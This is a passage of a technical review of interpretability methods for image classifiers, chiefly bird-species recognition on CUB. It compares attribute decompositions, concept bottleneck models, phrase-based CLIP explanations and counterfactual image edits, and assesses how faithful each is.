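To test the explanations, Vandenhende and colleagues use CUB's cleaned labels to list the attributes that one species of a pair has and the other lacks. An explanation counts as correct if its top attribute is on that list. They score regions from three methods the same way, using one swap per photograph.

| Source of the region | Top attribute is class-discriminative | First swap joins the same keypoint |
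|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vasconcelos (SCOUT) | 46.7% | 4.4% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 74.5% | 36.1% |

The last column repeats the ResNet-50 results from earlier in the report. They come from a layer slightly before the one used for the words, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

Vandenhende and colleagues credit the improvement to better matching between parts, since everything else was the same for the three methods. Better regions do seem to help, but swaps from Goyal and colleagues' method rarely join the same keypoint, and their top attribute still passes the test two-thirds of the time. The keypoint measure misses some good swaps, but probably not enough to explain this. More likely, many explanations pass even though they compare two different parts.

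The paper doesn't give a chance level, which makes 74.5 per cent hard to judge. Chance depends on the pair of species and the parts in the cell. If nine beak attributes are candidates and the species differ in three of them, a random choice is right a third of the time. Species that a classifier often confuses tend to share most of their attributes, so the average may be much lower. SCOUT's 46.7 per cent can't serve as a chance level, because the same detectors and class weights scored its regions. A more demanding comparison would keep the detectors but ignore the class weights, and name the attribute whose response differs most between the two cells. If that did as well, the decomposition would add nothing that the test can measure.

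Even a perfect score would not show that the classifier used the attribute. A program could take the names of the two species, look them up in the label table and print any beak attribute that differs. It would be right whenever the table contained such a difference, without examining the classifier. The test therefore checks whether an explanation agrees with what people have recorded about the birds, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. This agreement is still useful, because an explanation that names an attribute both species share won't help anyone tell them apart.

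An explanation can also fail the test and still be right about the classifier. If the network has mistaken shadows for stripes, an explanation that mentions stripes is correct but fails. Some of the 25.5 per cent of explanations that failed could therefore be faithful, and some of the 74.5 per cent that passed could be unfaithful.

A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the classifier's output. Tomczyk and colleagues do this for parts but not for attributes. In their transformer with ordinary attention, the explanation's importance ranking had a correlation of only 0.52 with the actual effects of the swaps.

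### Attributes that go together

Many bird attributes occur together. Species with a black crown often also have a black nape, so a detector trained on photographs of them may respond to either. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, and the concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions.

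This is a problem for a method that, as the supplement describes, drops most of the vocabulary before it fits the class weights. As an extreme case, suppose a class's weights are just the vector for "black nape", with length 1, and the vector for "black crown" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it (1 would mean the same direction). With both attributes on the list, the search picks "black nape" and leaves no residual. But if the detected parts are the crown, the forehead and an eye, "black nape" is not on the list. "Black crown" then gets a coefficient of 0.95, and the residual has a length of only 0.31. The explanation would name the crown instead of the nape, and the residual would be too small to reveal that an attribute was missing.

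Decomposing the weights with all 77 attributes before selecting the part would avoid this particular mistake, because the decomposition would credit the nape and give the crown a coefficient of zero. However, the two vectors are so similar that small errors in the detectors can determine which one the search picks first.

Erogullari and colleagues try to separate the vectors by training them all together and adding a penalty for any pair that isn't perpendicular. One of their tests uses computer-generated birds in which each type of beak appears with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. The vectors became almost perpendicular and largely kept their ability to detect the concepts. This was possible because each beak appears with other tails in the remaining 30 per cent of the birds. If two attributes had the same labels for every species, the penalty would produce arbitrary vectors.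 Perpendicular vectors make it easier to investigate which of two linked attributes the classifier uses, but they don't show which one it is.

Scores that consider one concept at a time are especially prone to this error. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without one artifact, the visible rim of a microscope lens, then tested it on photographs in which the rim often accompanied melanoma. A linear detector for the rim gave it up to 12 per cent of the total importance, although it had been absent from the training photographs. Their own method, which fits all the concepts and the diagnosis together and gives any shared credit to the strongest contributor, assigned the rim less than 1 per cent.

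In their simulated images, where they knew the true importance of every concept, raising the correlation between a used and an unused concept from 0 to 0.6 made the linear detector give the unused one 8 to 12 times as much credit. With their method, that credit hardly changed. They didn't test interpretable basis decomposition, which also fits its concepts jointly and so should be less vulnerable to this error than a single detector. Their method can't directly replace interpretable basis decomposition, because it describes what a layer represents across a whole set of photographs and doesn't explain individual decisions. But it does report the share that no concept explains, which would also be useful in explanations of bird classifications.

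### Detectors that learn something else

Vandenhende and colleagues report one failed explanation, "Add color blue to forehead", which they attribute to a wrong prediction by the attribute detectors. The class weights can't correct such an error, because the score multiplies them by the detector's response.

A detector can also make correct predictions without having learned its attribute. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), linear detectors classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested. This is little evidence that they learned the concepts, because the network had far more features than there were examples, and a linear detector can then fit almost any labels. CUB has more training photographs than ResNet-50 has last-layer features, but a detector can still match the cleaned labels by recognising the species, which the network has already learned to do.

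An extreme case shows how far this could distort the explanations. Suppose the weight vectors of all 200 species have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the "orange beak" detector is the sum of the orange-beaked species' vectors, scaled to length 1. A species' weights then overlap with the detector by $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the species has an orange beak, where $n$ is the number of such species, and by 0 if it doesn't. If all the detectors worked this way, the decomposition would give positive coefficients only to attributes that the label table lists for the species. It would favour rare attributes, since an attribute shared by four species gives an overlap of 0.5 and one shared by a hundred gives 0.1. Its explanations would do well in the test against the labels even if the network had no feature for the colour orange.

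Real weight vectors aren't perpendicular, and real detectors probably learn a mixture of the attribute and the species. One can estimate the mixture by inventing attributes, assigning each to a random set of species and training detectors for them. If "orange beak" is no easier to learn than an invented attribute, its detector has probably learned a list of species. Training each detector only on cells that contain its part might also help, though the features of those cells can still identify the species.

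Even a detector that responds to the right attribute can give misleading scores, because the best direction for detecting a concept often differs from the direction that carries it in the features. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) bases its method on this distinction. Suppose one feature measures orange plus brightness, a second measures brightness alone, and a third measures tail length plus brightness. A good detector for orange subtracts the second feature from the first, with weights (1, −1, 0). A class that depends only on tail length needs the weights (0, −1, 1). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both correct for brightness. If "orange" is on the list of attributes and "long tail" isn't, least squares will attribute part of the class's weights to orange, even though orange has no effect on the class score.

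### Evidence that can't appear

Zhou and colleagues allow only positive coefficients because they consider negated concepts harder to understand. This is reasonable for a living room, which people would rather explain by its sofa than by its lack of aeroplanes. But similar birds often differ because one lacks a feature the other has, and a classifier may learn to lower a species' score when it detects a striped wing. That species would need a negative coefficient for "striped wing", so the method leaves this evidence in the residual.

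Suppose the query shows a plain wing and the distractor a striped one, and the swap works mainly by lowering the score of the query's class. The explanation can include stripes only if they also raise the score of the distractor's class; otherwise, another attribute will rank first. The "remove" explanations don't solve this, because they name an attribute that the query has. Allowing negative coefficients would show the missing evidence, but it would also make the explanations longer and less intuitive. Some classifiers that compute the class from named attributes can include absent attributes in their explanations this way.

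### Choosing phrases without the classifier's weights

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues choose the words in a completely different way. Their system starts from the photograph and the predicted species:

1. A language model trained on descriptions of birds writes 100 candidate sentences for the species, such as one saying that a red bird has a red beak and a black face.
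2. A program extracts the attribute phrases, here "red bird", "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, which finds the region of an image that best fits a phrase, draws a box for each phrase and scores the match.
4. A further network, the phrase critic, combines the phrases, regions and match scores into one score for the sentence.
5. The system discards sentences that read badly and returns the one with the highest score.

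The critic is necessary because the grounding model's scores aren't comparable between parts. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than one for "yellow eye", since a belly has less definite edges. Hendricks and colleagues pair correct sentences with altered ones, in which "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak", and train the critic to score the correct sentence higher.

Online workers checked the results on 2,000 photographs. About 60 per cent of the sentences the critic chose contained only correct phrases, compared with 52 per cent when the system chose the most fluent sentence. The gain for individual phrases was much smaller, from 76.6 to 78.0 per cent correct. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described the beak as red.

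The critic can also help explain why a bird doesn't belong to another species. In *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) collect phrases that distinguish the other species and pick the one that fits the photograph worst. They use it to produce a sentence such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." People's descriptions of the photograph mentioned the supposedly missing attribute in 7.4 per cent of cases, compared with 16.3 per cent when the phrase was picked at random. The true error rate may be higher, because people don't mention everything they see.

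None of these steps uses the classifier's weights, and Hendricks and colleagues say their text isn't meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. If one classifier recognised cardinals by their faces and another by the branches they sit on, the system could write the same sentence about the black face for both. Interpretable basis decomposition can show how networks differ. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, several networks relied on "shoe" to recognise a shoe shop, but VGG-16 also gave weight to "boot" and "price tag", and AlexNet to "glass" and "check-in desk".

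The critic checks whether the named attribute is visible in a particular region of the photograph, which the difference $s' - s$ does not measure. It might have rejected an attribute that a faulty detector reported on a forehead. A combined system could use a critic to remove attributes that don't fit either photograph, then rank the rest by their effect on the gap between the class scores.

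## Building the vocabulary into the classifier

Translating a trained network's decisions into words leaves part of each decision, often most of it, unnamed. The alternative is to build a classifier that has to use the vocabulary. It first estimates which attributes the bird has, then predicts the species from those estimates alone, so the score has no unnamed residual.

### Two steps instead of one

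Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. It takes two equations:

$$a = g(x), \qquad y = f(a)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $a$ is a list of attribute estimates (112 of them for CUB) and $y$ is the species. The first function, $g$, is a large image network. For birds, the second is only a weighted sum for each species:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_j w_j^c a_j$$

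The constant $b_c$ belongs to class $c$, and attribute $j$ contributes $w_j^c a_j$ to the score. Subtracting one class score from another shows why the model prefers class $c$ to class $c'$:

$$S_c - S_{c'} = (b_c - b_{c'}) + \sum_j (w_j^c - w_j^{c'}) \, a_j$$

Suppose such a model gives the photograph of the Sacred Kingfisher 0.9 for "black bill" and 0.9 for "buff belly". If "black bill" has a weight of 2 for the Sacred Kingfisher and −1 for the Stork-billed Kingfisher, it adds 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 to the gap between the two species' scores. If "buff belly" has a weight of 1 for both, it adds nothing to the gap, even though the bird has a buff belly.

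Almost any network can become a bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one unit per attribute, and penalise wrong attribute predictions during training. They compare three training schemes. In the independent scheme, $f$ learns from the true attribute labels. In the sequential scheme, it learns from the estimates of an already trained $g$. The joint scheme trains both at once, so $g$ can shift its estimates in whatever way helps identify the species.

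| Training | Species accuracy | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.5% | 9.3% |

The attribute errors in the last row come from linear detectors that Koh and colleagues trained on the finished classifier's features. They conclude that if the useful attributes are known in advance, it is better to train with them than to try to recover them afterwards. But the comparison uses CUB's cleaned labels, so a network can get the attributes right by recognising the species.

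The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds became misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary classifier got 37.3 per cent of the birds right, and the joint bottleneck got 51.8 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears on many backgrounds, and the background is a poor clue to it.

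### Correcting an attribute

A user who disagrees with an attribute can overwrite its value and run $f$ again. Suppose the Sacred Kingfisher leads by 1.5, but the user can see that the bill isn't black. Changing the black-bill value from 0.9 to 0 reduces that lead by 2.7, so the Stork-billed Kingfisher wins by 1.2. Detectors added to a finished network don't offer this kind of correction. As Koh and colleagues point out, even if a detector predicts an attribute well, it is unclear how to edit the network's features so that only that attribute changes.

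In the tests, a simulated user made the corrections, taking the answers from the labels. One answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour attributes together, and the user answered only about visible parts. Corrections substantially raised the independent model's accuracy, but this took several groups of attributes, partly because the program picked the groups at random. Corrections did not improve the joint model, which was the most accurate of the three.

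Part of the reason may be that $f$ receives raw scores instead of probabilities in the joint model, so someone has to decide which raw score means "yes". Koh and colleagues used a very high or very low value from the training data. When they passed probabilities to $f$ instead, corrections worked better, but accuracy without corrections fell from 80.1 to 77.6 per cent.

Saralajew and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that the second step learns what a score means from the scores that the first step produces. If the score for "curved beak" depends on other clues to the species, $f$ learns to treat it as evidence of the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then supplies a number with a different meaning from the one $f$ learned. They didn't test corrections themselves, but their argument is consistent with the joint model's failure, since joint training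 favors scores that include such clues.

### Deciding by what is missing

An ordinary bottleneck model treats the attributes as independent once it has seen the photograph, so correcting "black crown" leaves its estimate for "black throat" unchanged. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, links them through hidden groups, each of which stands for a typical combination of attributes. The model estimates the probability $\pi_k(x)$ that the bird belongs to group $k$, and the probability $p_{kj}(x)$ of attribute $j$ within that group. The overall probability of the attribute is then

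$$p(a_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x) \, p_{kj}(x)$$

A correction changes only the weights of the groups. Suppose there are two equally likely groups, one of black birds and one of streaky brown birds. The probability of a black crown is 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, and the probability of a black throat is 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The model initially gives a black throat a probability of 0.45. If the user confirms the black crown, the groups' weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.73.

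With a ResNet-18 network, Park's model identifies 72.35 per cent of the birds in CUB correctly, compared with 67.26 per cent for an ordinary bottleneck that also passes on only yes-or-no attributes. After five corrections, the figures rise to 96.9 and 76.8 per cent. The test corrects the attributes with the least certain predictions, using cleaned labels that describe the species, so five corrections reveal a lot about which species the bird is. A real user would answer from the photograph, which often doesn't match those labels, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

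To explain a decision, Park compares the photograph with an average one. Attribute $j$ contributes

$$w_j^c \left( p(a_j = 1 \mid x) - \bar p_j \right)$$

to the score of class $c$, where $\bar p_j$ is the attribute's average probability over the training photographs. If the weight and the bracket are both negative, the contribution is positive. For example, an attribute with a weight of −2 and an average probability of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the score of a bird that certainly lacks it. The positive coefficients of Zhou and colleagues can't express such evidence.

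For one photograph of a Bank Swallow, the evidence consists almost entirely of missing attributes. The bird lacks the "perching-like" shape, an all-purpose bill, rounded wings, black wings and black upperparts. According to Park, such traits set swallows apart from CUB's many perching birds, which have a different shape but much the same size and colour. The explanation for a Rose-breasted Grosbeak mixes missing and present attributes. Its belly and breast are not of one solid colour, its breast is multi-coloured, and its tail has white above and below.

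The vocabulary may be one reason the swallow's explanation is so negative. CUB's full list of shapes includes "swallow-like", but the cleaning removes attributes that few species have, and CUB contains only a few swallow species. If the cleaning removed "swallow-like", the model has to describe a swallow by the attributes it lacks.

In these explanations, Park marks an attribute "NOT" when it is less likely than on average, even if it may be present. One of the grosbeak's attributes is "NOT black bill", although the model gives a black bill a probability of 20 per cent. Comparing a bird with the average also may not show how it differs from a particular species. Lacking a perching shape distinguishes a Bank Swallow from a sparrow but not from a Tree Swallow. To compare the two swallows, a user would need the difference between their class scores.

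### Matching descriptions to parts

In these models each attribute is a number with a label attached. PEEB uses written descriptions instead, which a user can edit. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, merge CUB's 15 parts into 12, for instance by combining the left and right wings. The language model GPT-4 then describes each part of each species in a few words, such as "conical, silver-gray" for the beak of a Painted Bunting. The classifier works as follows:

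1. A detector called OWL-ViT, which finds objects and parts from their names, picks out the 12 parts in the photograph and represents each as a list of numbers.
2. A text encoder turns each description into a list of the same length.
3. For each species, the program takes the dot product of every part with its description and adds up the 12 results.
4. The species with the highest total wins.

In symbols, with $v_p(x)$ for part $p$ in the photograph and $t_p^c$ for its description in species $c$,

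$$S_c = \sum_{p=1}^{12} v_p(x) \cdot t_p^c$$

Each term in the score is one part's contribution, so the terms together explain the whole score. GPT-4 needs a species' name to describe it, but the name is never an input to the classifier.

Most classifiers based on CLIP receive the species name. Menon and Vondrick improved CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3 to that name, and one could read the descriptions as the reasons for a decision. Pham and colleagues tested that reading on CUB by changing the names and descriptions.

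| Text supplied for each species | CLIP | Menon and Vondrick | PEEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name, plus descriptions if the method has them | 52.02% | 53.78% | – |
| Scientific name, plus descriptions if the method has them | 5.95% | 7.66% | – |
| Descriptions only | – | 5.89% | 64.33% |
| Common name, plus another species' descriptions | – | 52.88% | – |
| Another species' descriptions only | – | 0.59% | 0.88% |

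The descriptions hardly affected the decisions of Menon and Vondrick's classifier when the common name was included, so an explanation that quoted them would have been plausible but almost entirely unfaithful. PEEB does depend on its descriptions, as swapping them reduces its accuracy to near chance, which is 0.5 per cent for 200 species.

PEEB's accuracy doesn't show that it has learned what every description means. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions for 20 species and found that on average 45 per cent didn't accurately reflect the bird. One gives the Indigo Bunting a "pristine white" belly, although the male is blue underneath. PEEB can still do well despite such errors because it trained on nearly 295,000 photographs of about 10,800 species, paired with these same descriptions. For the 64.33 per cent result, Pham and colleagues removed CUB's test photographs from the training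 data but kept other photographs of the same species. PEEB could therefore have learned to link a wrong description to its species regardless of what the words mean. In a separate experiment that held out whole species, PEEB identified 41.74 per cent of the birds from those species, compared with 80.78 per cent for species it had trained on.

Editing PEEB's text descriptions can add a species without further training. PEEB mistook an Eastern Bluebird, which was not on its list, for an Indigo Bunting. To add the bluebird, Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 descriptions and changed two, making the throat "rusty" and the wings "blue with black tips". The match rose from 0.30 to 0.43 for the throat and from 0.57 to 0.74 for the wings, which was enough for PEEB to identify the bird correctly. The margin was slim, with a probability of 4.5 per cent against 3.3 for the bunting, and this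 is a single example. However, revising some of the descriptions also raised accuracy for the species concerned by about 10 percentage points.

After further training on CUB, PEEB reaches 88.80 per cent accuracy, close to the 90.10 per cent of the best conventional classifier in the comparison. Hidden parts remain a weakness because PEEB always adds up 12 matches, and a tail outside the frame may still contribute to the score.

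### Explaining CLIP with thousands of phrases

CLIP can choose between any classes that someone can name, which makes a fixed list of bird attributes too narrow. It turns the photograph and each class name into vectors and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, rebuild this comparison from thousands of phrases. A matrix $A$, with one column per phrase, converts the photograph's vector $v$ and the class name's vector $t_c$ into one value per phrase. The class score is the sum of the products:

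$$S_c = \sum_j (vA)_j \, (t_c A)_j$$

A phrase contributes a lot if both the photograph and the class name have a high value for it. Training $A$ balances two penalties. One keeps each column close to CLIP's vector for its phrase, and the other keeps the new class probabilities close to CLIP's.

The rebuilt classifier is nearly as accurate as CLIP. Ozdemir and colleagues take the harmonic mean of its accuracy on species inside the training set and its accuracy on species outside it, which is low if either accuracy is low. On CUB this mean is 46.5 per cent, compared with 47.4 for CLIP. Two earlier methods that also describe images with phrases scored 18.9 and 7.0.

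The phrases themselves are much less convincing. For the Crested Auklet, a small seabird of the North Pacific, the ten highest-ranked phrases include "a seabird" and "a red crest on the head", but also "Scotland", "Ireland" and "plankton". Auklets eat plankton, but a photo of the bird wouldn't show it. The phrases for Brandt's Cormorant include "other whales", and those for the American Goldfinch include "chili peppers". Such phrases are available because Ozdemir and colleagues combined 370 phrases for birds with 4,751 written for ImageNet, whose classes are much more varied.

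Even the sensible-looking phrase, "a red crest on the head", is wrong, because the auklet's crest is dark and only its bill is orange-red. The phrase also appears in the lists for the American Goldfinch, the Green Violetear (a hummingbird) and the Red-faced Cormorant, so it does little to distinguish the auklet.

Ozdemir and colleagues show that the phrases affect the rebuilt score. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, removing the ten most important phrases changed 16.9 per cent of decisions, while removing ten random ones changed 1.4 per cent. But more than four in five decisions stayed the same without any of the phrases a user would see. A photograph activated 490 phrases on average, so a list of ten leaves most of them out.

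It is also doubtful whether the columns still mean what their phrases say. After training on the same 100 classes, a column had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with CLIP's original vector for its phrase. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as a sign that the column has kept its meaning, but it is weak evidence, because the original vectors of two different phrases already had an average similarity of 0.69. The comparison doesn't prove that the meanings are lost, since all the columns may have shifted together and kept their differences.

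### Stating attributes before naming the bird

A multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, can write out its reasons before it answers. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, train one to do this with attributes. For each training photograph, they build an explanation from the known species:

1. A decision tree finds a short series of typical attributes that separates the species from the others. The program keeps those that appear in the photograph.
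2. If photographs of other species share all of these, a second tree adds more attributes that this bird has.
3. If some species still fit, a third tree rules them out with attributes that they have and this bird lacks.
4. A template turns the result into sentences.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, first on questions about single attributes and then on these explanations. Its accuracy on CUB reached 83.69 per cent, compared with 82.40 per cent when they trained it on the species names without explanations. Before this training, asking the model to reason step by step had lowered its accuracy from 33.21 to 26.89 per cent.

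Each explanation uses only about seven of CUB's 312 attributes, which makes it far easier to read than a sum over 112 attributes. The explanations vary enough between photographs that 301 of the attributes appear at least once. But only 65.03 per cent of the statements agree with CUB's labels. The figure is 62.34 per cent for statements that an attribute is present and 69.92 per cent for statements that one is absent. The figure for absent attributes is rather low, since any one bird lacks most of the 312, though the third tree is designed to pick attributes that similar species have.

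Some of the disagreements must be errors in the labels. Even so, the model identifies five-sixths of the species correctly while getting a third of its reasons wrong, so it may not depend much on those reasons. It doesn't have to, because it can still use the photograph when it names the bird. WISE therefore lacks the guarantee that a bottleneck provides, and its sentences need the same faithfulness tests as an explanation added afterwards.

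### Choosing between a new classifier and a translation

Lost accuracy no longer seems a strong reason to avoid a built-in vocabulary. The joint model lost 2.4 percentage points in 2020, and PEEB came within 1.3 points of a leading conventional classifier in 2024, although the networks and training data differed. But some of the accuracy may come from leakage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks that pass on graded scores leak more information about the class than those that pass on only a yes or no, but the yes-or-no versions are often less accurate.

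The amount of annotation work depends on the design. The original bottleneck needs attribute labels for its training photographs, which is realistic for birds but expensive where only a specialist can judge the attributes. Generated phrases avoid this work but introduce errors such as the bunting's white belly. Part labels can take much less work. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) describes a model that still needs attribute labels but predicts each part-attribute only from a feature list assigned to its part. With keypoints on about 27 photographs, the model points to the right parts about three-quarters as well as with keypoints on all the training photographs, and its species accuracy hardly changes.

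A bottleneck is clearly better if users are supposed to correct the system, for example when a birdwatcher can see the wing colour but doesn't know the species. In that case, designers should choose the training scheme by how well the model responds to corrections, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate.

A new bottleneck model does little to explain a classifier already in use, because its explanations apply only to itself. Converting the existing network only partly solves this problem. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), one existing method turns a layer of a trained network into a bottleneck using only a small set of labelled examples. The converted network keeps much of the original computation, but it is a different classifier because its later steps now have to work through the named attributes.

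A converted model should at least give the same answers as the original. Ozdemir and colleagues' version of CLIP does so for 84 per cent of CUB's photographs. It can't explain CLIP's answers for the other 16 per cent because its own are different, and even where the two models agree, they may reach the answer in different ways. An organisation that can replace its classifier can accept these differences and judge the new model on its own merits. But if it must explain its old network's past decisions, it still needs a translation of that network, including an account of the share that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

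## Testing a named attribute by changing it

If the colour of the bill led a classifier to choose Sacred Kingfisher over Stork-billed Kingfisher, repainting the black bill red and changing nothing else should weaken that choice. Swapping cells doesn't test this, because it changes the bill's colour, length and shape at once. A decomposition score doesn't test it either, because it only divides up a score the network has already computed.

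To measure the effect of an edit, let $G(x) = S_c(x) - S_{c'}(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over the other class for photograph $x$. If $x_t$ is the same photograph with attribute $t$ changed, the effect of the change is

$$E_t = G(x) - G(x_t)$$

A large effect supports the explanation only if the edit changes a single attribute. If the bill also grows, for example, its size may be responsible. The image also has to stay realistic, because the classifier may otherwise be responding to something absent from its training data. As a control, the test needs an equally large edit to an attribute that shouldn't matter.

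Suppose repainting the bill lowers the lead by 2.0. If an equally strong colour change to an equally large patch of the legs lowers it by 1.8, most of the effect probably comes from disturbing the photograph at all. If the change to the legs lowers it by only 0.1, bill colour is a much better explanation. Two colour changes can be matched by area and average change per pixel, but it is less clear how to match a longer bill with a striped wing.

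### Finding attributes with an image generator

StylEx, a method from *Explaining in Style* (2021), uses a search to choose the attributes. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a generator called StyleGAN2 turns the list back into an image. The generator contains thousands of numbers called style coordinates, many of which each control one visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

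An ordinary generator may leave out details that a classifier depends on. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input, and penalises it during training if the classifier scores the redrawn image differently from the original. The search for attributes then works like this:

1. Take images that the classifier doesn't assign to a chosen class. Move each style coordinate up and down in each image, and record how the score for that class changes.
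2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring coordinates that raise the score in both directions.
3. Set aside the images in which this change had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

People name the attributes after the search, by watching animations of each change, so the search isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. In one test, participants saw two examples of an attribute and then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the subject of the images. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For every attribute but one, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the attribute that most influenced a classifier of perceived age.

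The next test measured how often changing up to ten attributes changed the classifier's decision. The first column of results uses coordinates chosen because their values differ between images with different labels. The second column uses the StylEx search on an ordinary generator, and the third uses the same search on a generator trained with the classifier.

| Classifier | Chosen by label | Search, ordinary generator | Search, generator trained with classifier |
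|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns of results come from the same kind of generator, but their results for faces differ greatly. Attributes chosen only because they differ between the labels seldom changed the classifier's decision. The generator may also need the classifier to produce useful eye images. Without the classifier, every generated retina looked healthy, so no edit could add signs of disease.

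These percentages come from changing several attributes together, so they don't show that any single attribute decided how an image was classified. Cats and dogs differ so much that it took 40 attributes to change 94 per cent of the decisions. For birds, the method found four attributes that affect the score for Brewer's Blackbird and resemble entries in CUB's list, but the tests in the table and those with participants used images of other subjects.

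StylEx also can't test an attribute on request. If no coordinate changes bill colour alone, StylEx can't answer the question about the kingfisher. Because the generator is trained with the classifier, it might also learn to add faint patterns that affect the score but that people don't notice. A viewer would then attribute the patterns' effect to the visible change that came with them.

### Confining the edit to one region

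Generators often change too much. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows an earlier method turning a jay into a bulbul. The method altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had affected the classifier's decision.

One method changes only the pixels inside a chosen region. It uses a model trained to fill in missing parts of photographs, and adjusts the filling at each step to raise the classifier's score for the target class. Users can draw the region or have a program outline a named object. The method can also choose the region itself by adding up pixel importance within small square cells and selecting the most important cells until they cover, for example, 10 per cent of the image.

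With regions of that size, the edits changed 94.7 per cent of decisions between zebras and sorrel horses, and all decisions between cheetahs and cougars and between two breeds of cat. The earlier method that produced the most realistic images changed only 57.8 per cent of the zebra and horse decisions. A standard measure of how far edited images differ from real ones fell from 33.1 to 8.0, which must be partly because the edits left nine-tenths of each photograph untouched.

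These examples are easier to interpret than the bulbul example. Making some lemons more orange, without changing the other fruit in the picture, changed the classifier's answer from "lemon" to "orange". Adding a tiger's colouring to a cat's paws changed the answer to "tiger", and so did adding it to the snout alone.

Sobieski and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to the control this kind of test needs. They matched photographs at random with irregular regions covering 10 to 20 per cent of the image. Edits inside these regions still changed 87.6 per cent of the zebra and horse decisions, and about 97 per cent for the other two pairs. The researchers present this result as a sign of the method's versatility, which is fair for an editing tool. For an explanation, though, a changed decision is weak evidence that the region mattered to the original decision, because edits to almost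 any region can have this effect when the classifier guides the filling.

The edits show what could move the classifier's decision towards the other class, but not which features of the original photograph led to its decision. Editing a region also may not isolate one attribute, since the filling can change a bill's colour, texture and shape together. Testing the colour would require changing only the colour inside the bill's outline, without guidance from the classifier.

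### Attributes that change together

In a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair often occurs with heavy makeup and mostly on women. An edit meant to change hair colour may therefore change the apparent gender as well. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to prevent this by editing an image's features one direction at a time:

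$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

Here $z$ holds the features that a large pretrained network computes from the photograph, $v_k$ is the direction for one concept, and $\delta_k$ is the size of the change. The program keeps the concept within the range found in real images, and a second network turns the new features into a picture. An edit counts as verified only if the intended concept has changed and the picture changes the decision of the classifier under study.

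They applied this to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars on railways. Pairs of pictures from before and after the edits showed that one of the directions with the most verified changes stood for a central view along a receding track. Its automatic name was "tracks", which would suggest that the classifier used rails in general as a shortcut. Another direction, named "bin", changed the body of the railway car. A reader who saw only the names would have misunderstood both directions, so someone still has to look at the results before naming a direction, even when an edit isolates it.

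Bender and colleagues then used the edited images to retrain the classifier so that it relied less on the view of the track. Its average accuracy across groups of images with and without that view rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, cutting errors by about a fifth. The improvement is some evidence that the shortcut was real and not a product of the editing.

Isolating an attribute can conflict with keeping the image realistic. The generator in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the correlations in its training data. When it makes a face more male, it removes makeup but keeps long hair, because the data include men with long hair. If an edit contradicts these correlations, the generator largely suppresses the edit.

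A generator trained on bird photographs would have had no examples of a Sacred Kingfisher with a red bill. If it were used to turn the bill red, it might leave the bill black, or change the colour but also enlarge the bill. If the bill stayed black, the classifier's score would hardly change, and a careless reader might conclude that colour doesn't matter. This problem is worst for attributes that always occur together, which are also the ones that most need a test to tell them apart.

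People can catch failed edits. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators check whether the intended attribute changed in each edited face and whether the other attributes stayed the same. The same checks would work just as well for edits to a bird's bill.

### Changes that nobody can see

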